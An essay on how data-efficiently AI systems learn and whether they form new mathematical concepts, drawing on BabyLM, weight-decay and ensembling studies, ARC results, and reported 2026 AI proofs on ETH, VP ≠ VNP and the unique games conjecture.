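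These are crude substitutes for a parent and home surroundings, so they don't show that children gain little from either. In the larger category, the new 2025 entries also scored below the organisers' strongest comparison models. The best new entry in Charpentier and colleagues' results scored 58.4 on language tasks, while versions of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, reached 63.0 under the new limit on passes through the training data.

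The challenge's organisers looked into testing the models on some tasks by prompting alone, with no extra training or worked examples, but concluded that models trained on so few words don't develop reliable in-context learning. They cite research in which the parts of a network that support in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 19 times the challenge's upper limit. Large models may therefore need much of their data to learn how to learn from a prompt, in addition to what they need for grammar and facts.

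### Getting more from the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (*Pre-training under infinite compute*, 2025) tested how good a model can get with unlimited computing power but a fixed amount of text, in this case 200 million tokens from the web. With standard settings, making many passes through the text or using a larger network eventually made predictions worse, because the network fitted accidental patterns in its training text.

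Much stronger weight decay solved this problem. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger networks always did better on the same text, and the results closely followed

$$\text{loss} = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in billions. The formula gives a loss of 3.60 for 300 million weights and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. A larger network therefore needs less data to reach a given loss, at least up to a point.

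This could explain part of the human advantage. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, about 60 times as many as V4-Pro has weights, though nobody knows whether a connection and a weight are comparable. But under the formula, the loss never falls below 3.43 however large the network is, so size alone would not be enough with this method.

Kim and colleagues got below that floor by training three networks separately, each with 300 million weights, and averaging their outputs. They estimate that an unlimited number of unlimitedly large networks, trained with heavy weight decay, would match the best result of the standard method with 5.17 times less data. More practically, they trained a single network with 300 million weights to imitate eight others, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. In a separate test on mathematical text, their method did better with 4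 billion tokens than standard training did with 73 billion.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with 100 million tokens, which is about 75 million words. Their method starts from Solomonoff's idea of averaging over many explanations of the data:

1. A network with 1.8 billion weights goes through the text again and again. Every two passes, the researchers save a copy, then raise the learning rate so that the network moves on to a different solution.
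2. After the first few copies, each new one learns from the previous copy's predictions as well as from the text.
3. The researchers use held-out text to decide how much weight each copy gets in the final average.

After 960 passes in total, the combined copies predicted new text as well as a standard model would with 12.9 times as much data. On three sets of simple questions, the gain was 16-fold. Most of both gains came from established methods, since averaging eight separately trained networks alone gave gains of about 10-fold on prediction and 12-fold on the questions.

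The final system answered 49% of the questions correctly in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. It was trained on only 100 million tokens and matched a standard model trained on 1.6 billion, which is impressive, but V4-Pro was trained on about 20,000 times as many tokens as that standard model. The 16-fold gain is also far below the factor of 1,000 that would surprise Benson-Tilsen, and it came from training on the same text hundreds of times.

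Developers of the largest models had little reason to find these methods earlier. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that the best weight decay rises as data becomes scarcer relative to computing power, and that heavy weight decay worsens results when data is plentiful. Part of the gap between machines and people therefore results from what developers were trying to achieve. The experiments so far account for about a factor of ten, and nobody has shown that the rest of the gap would close in the same way.

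### Solving puzzles without a library

Small networks trained only on ARC puzzles are a more extreme test. Two of them, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, improve an answer by repeatedly passing their intermediate results back through the same layers. ARC Prize credited much of their success to this repetition.

Mithil Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (March 2026) describes an ordinary transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single gaming graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, about the same as the Tiny Recursive Model and more than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Three months earlier, Vakde's *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* reported 27.5% for about two dollars.

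The network's training data consisted of about 1,000 puzzles, along with recoloured, rotated and mirrored copies. It included the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, but not their answers. Each puzzle had its own set of adjustable numbers, in which the network could record what was specific to that puzzle's rule. Without these numbers, the score fell to 24%. It also fell to 24% when the network received the cells as one long line instead of as positions in a grid. When Vakde trained a separate network on each puzzle, the score was 20%.

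This is good evidence that a neural network can learn unfamiliar rules without training on a large body of human writing. The drop from 44% to 20% suggests that much of its success came from ideas that several puzzles share, so variety mattered even here. But Vakde chose ARC partly because the training puzzles contain every concept the evaluation puzzles need. The evaluation puzzles are also public, so the network might do worse on hidden ones. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it solved only 7%, about half as many as AlexNot solved without a neural network.

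Vakde argues that ARC-AGI-1 and 2 should now measure how little data a system needs, with artificial practice puzzles banned. That would bring the benchmarks closer to Chollet's original idea of skill-acquisition efficiency.

### Fast in the prompt, slow in the weights

Current systems generally need far more examples to learn a rule in their weights than to learn it from a prompt. Given "5 becomes 19" and "8 becomes 22" in a prompt, a good model will immediately infer that the rule is to add 14. Treutlein and colleagues used about 5,000 training examples for each such function to put it into GPT-3.5's weights, though they weren't looking for the smallest number that would work.

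A model doesn't retain what it learns from a prompt, so Astra would have to learn a game again in a new session unless someone gave it its old notes. Prompts are also limited in length. DeepSeek-V4's models can take in a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words. A child who hears 10 million words a year hears that many in about four weeks.

Continual learning means that a system keeps learning from its experience after its release, without losing what it already knows. Running gradient descent on new data can erase old skills, because the same weights hold both old skills and new ones. A network that has learned addition modulo 97 and then trains only on addition modulo 101 will tend to forget the first task as it learns the second. Developers can prevent this by mixing in old data, but then every update requires more computation. Test-time training avoids the problem by discarding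 the changes after each task, so the system doesn't retain what it learned.

Demis Hassabis counts continual learning among the abilities that AI systems still need for human-level general intelligence. A new employee makes mistakes, learns how the organisation works and is much more useful after a year. A model with fixed weights has the same skills on its thousandth day as on its first, apart from whatever is in its notes. Notes work well for a maze's rules, which fit into a few lines, but less well for knowledge that is hard to write down, such as a sense of which research ideas are worth pursuing. *DeepSeek-V4* presents very long prompts as a foundation for exploring "online learning", a future method in which a system learns as it works.

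In 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a related distinction, borrowed from psychology, between crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge and practised skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to deal with new problems. He thinks current models have a great deal of crystallised intelligence and less fluid intelligence, and that people overestimate them because the two go together in humans. He divides fluid intelligence into a short-term kind, adapting to a new task on the spot, and a long-term kind, how efficiently a system learns over a longer period. He thinks AI systems are relatively better at the short-term kind.

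The evidence fits this division well. Astra's quick grasp of new games is short-term adaptation, while the thousands of examples for GPT-3.5 and the hundreds of passes in q0 involve slower learning.

Some people who discussed Greenblatt's view with him suspected a simpler cause, that models have never practised learning over several days because they train mostly on much shorter tasks. Greenblatt replied that people need very little such practice. He thinks that someone who had only done varied and difficult eight-hour projects would struggle at first with a year-long one but would probably succeed. One critic, who had taught philosophy, remembered students who had written only short essays and had trouble with longer ones. The critic and Greenblatt agreed that people need few examples of long projects, so the argument returns to data efficiency.

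Greenblatt doesn't expect the weakness to last. His median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research within about five and a half years, and he expects systems to overtake people in fluid intelligence between three months and four years after that. He thinks systems that learn slowly could still get that far with enough training on relevant tasks.

Slow learning in the weights would matter less if AI systems could create their own practice problems. A model that met an unfamiliar kind of problem could write thousands of similar ones, train on them by reinforcement learning and keep what it learned. This would take far more examples than a person needs, but computers could generate them easily. The system would have to be able to check its own answers, which is easy when the answer is a program or a proof and hard when it is a business decision whose results take years to appear.

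## Whether AI systems form new concepts

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and computer science, including some that specialists had worked on for decades. The models can't have copied the answers, because nobody had found them. But a proof can be new without containing a new concept, since many proofs apply a familiar tool to a problem where nobody had thought to use it.

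### Standards set in advance

Demis Hassabis said in January 2025 that one of his benchmarks for general intelligence had always been whether a system could invent its own scientific hypotheses, not just prove existing ones. He asked whether a system could invent Go, or come up with relativity using only the information Einstein had. He thought the systems of the time were far from doing so.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's standard was that an AI system should form new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often. Novelty alone would not impress him, because a short script could define thousands of kinds of mathematical space by combining known properties at random, and he guessed that some of them would be new and useful. He would have been far more impressed if a model had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature.

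Benson-Tilsen was also unmoved by AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind that found ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the system keeps the best versions. He expected gains like this on any problem that involves a lot of algebra a computer can work through. He thought that inventing mathematical concepts involved much more than algebra, and that it would be a fairly strong sign of general intelligence if a system did it.

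### 372 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 372 open problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. Aaronson (2026), also a complexity theorist, reports that OpenAI tried its latest internal model on about 4,000 problems, which means it solved roughly one in eleven. Each solution took about three hours of heavy computing on average. The model was a general one, and Aaronson thought OpenAI might offer it to ChatGPT customers within a couple of months.

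People had posed these problems, so solving them doesn't meet Hassabis's demand for new hypotheses. The solutions could still contain concepts that meet Benson-Tilsen's standard, but finding out requires examining the proofs. OpenAI's most famous result, the solution on 8 September of the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, is a poor place to start because people and the model both contributed to it. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the debate over how much each contributed. Their contributions are better documented for some of the later results.

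### A faster method for 3-SAT

In 3-SAT, the solver must set $n$ variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. One condition might be "Ann comes to dinner, or Bob comes, or Carl stays at home". Trying every combination takes up to $2^n$ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. People had found faster methods, but in the worst case each extra variable still multiplied the time by a fixed factor greater than 1. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method could avoid this, which became known as the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

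In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-written proof that ETH is false. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes a time of about

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

As $n$ grows, the exponent shrinks as a fraction of $n$, but extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden by the $O$, the fraction is about 0.66 when $n$ is $2^{100}$ and 0.13 when $n$ is $2^{10{,}000}$. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so the algorithm is useless in practice. ETH is still false, because it concerns what happens as $n$ grows without limit.

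According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core of the other algorithm on 16 October with no human input. It wrote 14 million tokens, or about ten million words, in the process. Anthropic's researchers then helped improve the presentation, and the paper's page lists human understanding of it as "some parts". The 92 references include work on tensors (grids of numbers with more than two dimensions) and octonions (an eight-dimensional number system). This suggests that part of the novelty came from combining tools from distant fields, though a reference list can't show how much each tool mattered.

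Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary proof in 18 pages. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT was "invaluable" for exploring definitions and approaches. The quick simplifications are a good sign that the original proofs contained ideas people could use, not just a huge calculation.

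### The permanent and the determinant

For a grid of four numbers with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger grids, both combine one product for each way of choosing one entry from every row with no two in the same column. A 20-by-20 grid has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such products. The minus signs in the determinant make a shortcut possible, so a computer can calculate the determinant almost instantly. The fastest known method for the permanent takes about $2^n$ steps for an $n$-by-$n$ grid.

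Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no method built from additions and multiplications could compute the permanent within a fixed power of $n$ steps, such as $n^3$ or $n^{10}$. Specialists write this as VP ≠ VNP. It is an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which holds that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that the permanent needs at least

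$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

steps. Ignoring the constant again, this is $n$ raised to the power $(\log n)^{1/3}$. That power reaches 3 when $n$ is about 134 million and 10 when $n$ is $2^{1{,}000}$, and it keeps rising, so it eventually passes any fixed power.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic said an internal Claude model discovered the result and wrote both the 70-page paper and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Researchers helped with the presentation.

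The proof ends with diagonalization, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization constructs something that differs from every item on a list, much as a sequence can defeat a predictor if every bit is the opposite of the one predicted. The harder part came earlier, and Aaronson describes it as a highly nontrivial kind of compression. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), identifies a variant of an existing idea, Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum. The proof uses this variant to split the problem into two cases, then handles one by diagonalization and the other by an argument about matrix rank. By these descriptions, the model changed one known tool and combined it with others in a new way.

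For years, the geometric complexity theory programme had approached the problem through the advanced fields of algebraic geometry and representation theory. Fortnow notes that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. The difficulty of a problem therefore doesn't reliably show whether its solution contains a new concept. But the result also weakens Benson-Tilsen's case, because a system that recombines old ideas well can evidently achieve more than many people expected.

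OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with a slightly weaker bound, and Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. Two models trained on much the same literature may both have found an approach that the literature already made possible. That wouldn't make the discovery trivial, since human mathematicians also sometimes make the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus.

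### A strange new code

The best candidate for a new concept is in OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture, which was part of the October release. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations such as $x_1 - x_2 = 5$, all on a clock with $p$ hours. The goal is to find values that satisfy as many of the equations as possible. If some set of values satisfies every equation, it is easy to find, because choosing $x_1$ determines $x_2$, and so on down the chain. But if 1% of the equations are wrong, the errors spread along the chain.

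Subhash Khot conjectured that, on a large enough clock, finding values that satisfy just 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even if some set of values satisfies 99% of them. If so, a fast method for finding such values would also give a fast method for 3-SAT and thousands of other hard problems. The conjecture implies that, for many practical problems, even finding a roughly right answer is hard.

Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She spent weeks studying OpenAI's proof with Khot, other specialists and GPT-6 Astra. In a talk summary that Aaronson published, she says the innovation is a new code, which she calls "Hadamard with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with enough repetition that checking a few places can reveal errors. When she first read the proof, she told Aaronson that the code was "some alien craziness"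 rather than either of the two she might have expected. She also found smaller ideas interesting in their own right, such as a simple quadratic function that behaves like a linear one.

The model defined a new mathematical object, a code, to solve a problem, rather than only applying a known tool in a new place. A leading specialist considered this code the central part of the proof. It still builds on an old one, the Hadamard code, and Moshkovitz's first impression was that a proof with a more natural code might exist, in which case this one may turn out to be a curiosity.

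Benson-Tilsen's frequency requirement may be the easier one to meet. If one in fifty of the 372 solutions contained a concept as good as this code, the model produced about seven such concepts in a single release. Quality will take longer to judge. He said he would find it surprising and alarming if mathematicians took many concepts directly from a model's reasoning and used them in further theory. By early December 2026, the new code had been public for only two months.

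### Proofs that few people understand

Many mathematicians were unhappy with how the results reached them. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The declaration accepted that language models could solve major problems but criticised the conduct of AI companies. In October, Terence Tao, one of the 25, warned that AI was producing proofs faster than people could understand them (Radar Digital, *Terence Tao warns of mathematics crisis with AI*).

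Moshkovitz found the unique games paper so badly written that she could not read it without help from an AI system. Such complaints are relevant to concept formation because a good concept usually makes a proof easier to follow. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that mathematics aims more at understanding than at answers, and that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. If so, a system that produces only answers will be bad at choosing questions, the ability Hassabis asked for.

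Human proofs have had the same fault. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that in 1985 he checked every step of an early manuscript by Johan Håstad, but had no intuition for the proof to offer when his supervisor asked. He really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a new proof based on Kolmogorov complexity. An obscure proof can therefore contain an important idea that somebody else makes clear.

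In such cases, it is hard to decide who formed the concept. A model may find a construction that works while a person finds the short description that makes it useful elsewhere. The division of labour varies. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. They said AI had generated the main ideas almost unaided, and they had verified and simplified the result. Mazor and Pass described nearly the reverse. Models can also help explain results. When Moshkovitz asked Astra to state clearly what one part of the unique games proof achieved, it combined claims from throughout the paper.

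### Training on old text

Hassabis's question about relativity suggests a more controlled experiment. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1905, when Einstein published special relativity, and see whether it could work out the theory. They would know which later ideas were missing from its training data, but nobody can know this for a commercial model.

The result would be hard to score because Hendrik Lorentz had published the theory's main equations by 1904, and a model that wrote them down might only be repeating him. Einstein's contribution was to derive them from two simple principles and give up the idea that time is the same for everyone. Benson-Tilsen's proposed test on angular momentum had a similar problem, because the cross product already contains much of the answer. Old text also needs careful cleaning, since a modern preface or a wrongly dated book could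 reveal what the model is supposed to discover.

Success in an experiment that trained a model only on text from before 1905 would be much more informative than failure. Far less text survives from that period than the trillions of words used to train current models, so the model might fail just because it had too little training data to be good at anything. The BabyLM models, which were also trained on relatively little text, couldn't reliably learn from a prompt.

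Open problems provide a similar control, because the full solution isn't in any existing text, and they avoid the shortage of text. But this control doesn't measure how much of the solution already existed in pieces. For VP ≠ VNP, those pieces included diagonalization, rank arguments and Strassen's work.

### Answers that a computer can check

The day after OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where computers can check the answers, "with no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had not explained how the system worked, how it was trained or how often it failed. Of these, Aaronson's figures cover only how often it failed.

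The proof assistant Lean can check whether a proof is correct, so a model can use it to practise writing proofs, but it can't check whether a definition is worth having. One indirect test may be the length of later proofs, which a good concept should reduce and a computer can measure. Mathematicians would still have to decide which later proofs matter.

Evidence from outside mathematics suggests that the ability isn't confined to checkable tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models could complete about half of a set of checkable tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. METR also found that models were improving at tasks that are hard to score, though it is difficult to establish how good they are at these.

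OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents had uneven success at its own research. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models. Programs are usually easier to test than most kinds of work, so ease of checking can't fully explain the difference. In all these tasks, a person had already decided what was worth doing.

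A checkable answer is also not enough to make a problem solvable. A proof that P ≠ NP would be as easy to check as the others, and Aaronson assumes that OpenAI tried to find one. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the problem needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he added that he doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every setting of the weights in a neural network, and he thinks nobody has a good approach.

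A reader called Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months. His example was the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. Proving it must once have seemed hopeless because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement, but people did it with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler proposed it. The proof of VP ≠ VNP also had to rule out infinitely many methods, though only those that use addition and multiplication.

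### How people changed their forecasts

Fortnow's past predictions are a reason for caution about such limits. In 2022, he described his "dream task" for AI as filling in the details of one of his informal proofs and verifying it, and he thought this was a long way off. He now admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs within five years, and he has given up predicting what it will prove next. Aaronson doesn't know whether a proof of P ≠ NP will come the next day or in a year.

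The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. This fits Abram Demski's argument that a system could achieve a lot by working out what existing knowledge implies. But Patel's forecast also assumes that the progress will carry over to fields where answers are harder to check.

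Others expect a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

De Toffoli and Duede report that Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved in the Navier–Stokes dispute, spoke of "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" in mathematics. Deep Blue could play only chess, whereas OpenAI's model solved problems in number theory, combinatorics, algebraic geometry, analysis and computer science. People who think all intelligence is specialised can still treat mathematics as one more speciality, but it would be a very wide one.

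Before these results, someone asked Benson-Tilsen whether AI solutions to two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had changed his mind. He answered "Very little / hard to evaluate" and pointed out that proving something new is much easier than thinking of a concept that mathematicians find interesting. He added that even this second category might be too loose, because an AI might find such concepts without getting much closer to general intelligence. He may be right, but this makes his position harder to test. The new code in the unique games proof is close to the kind of evidence he originally asked for, and he would need to say in advance what example would be more convincing.
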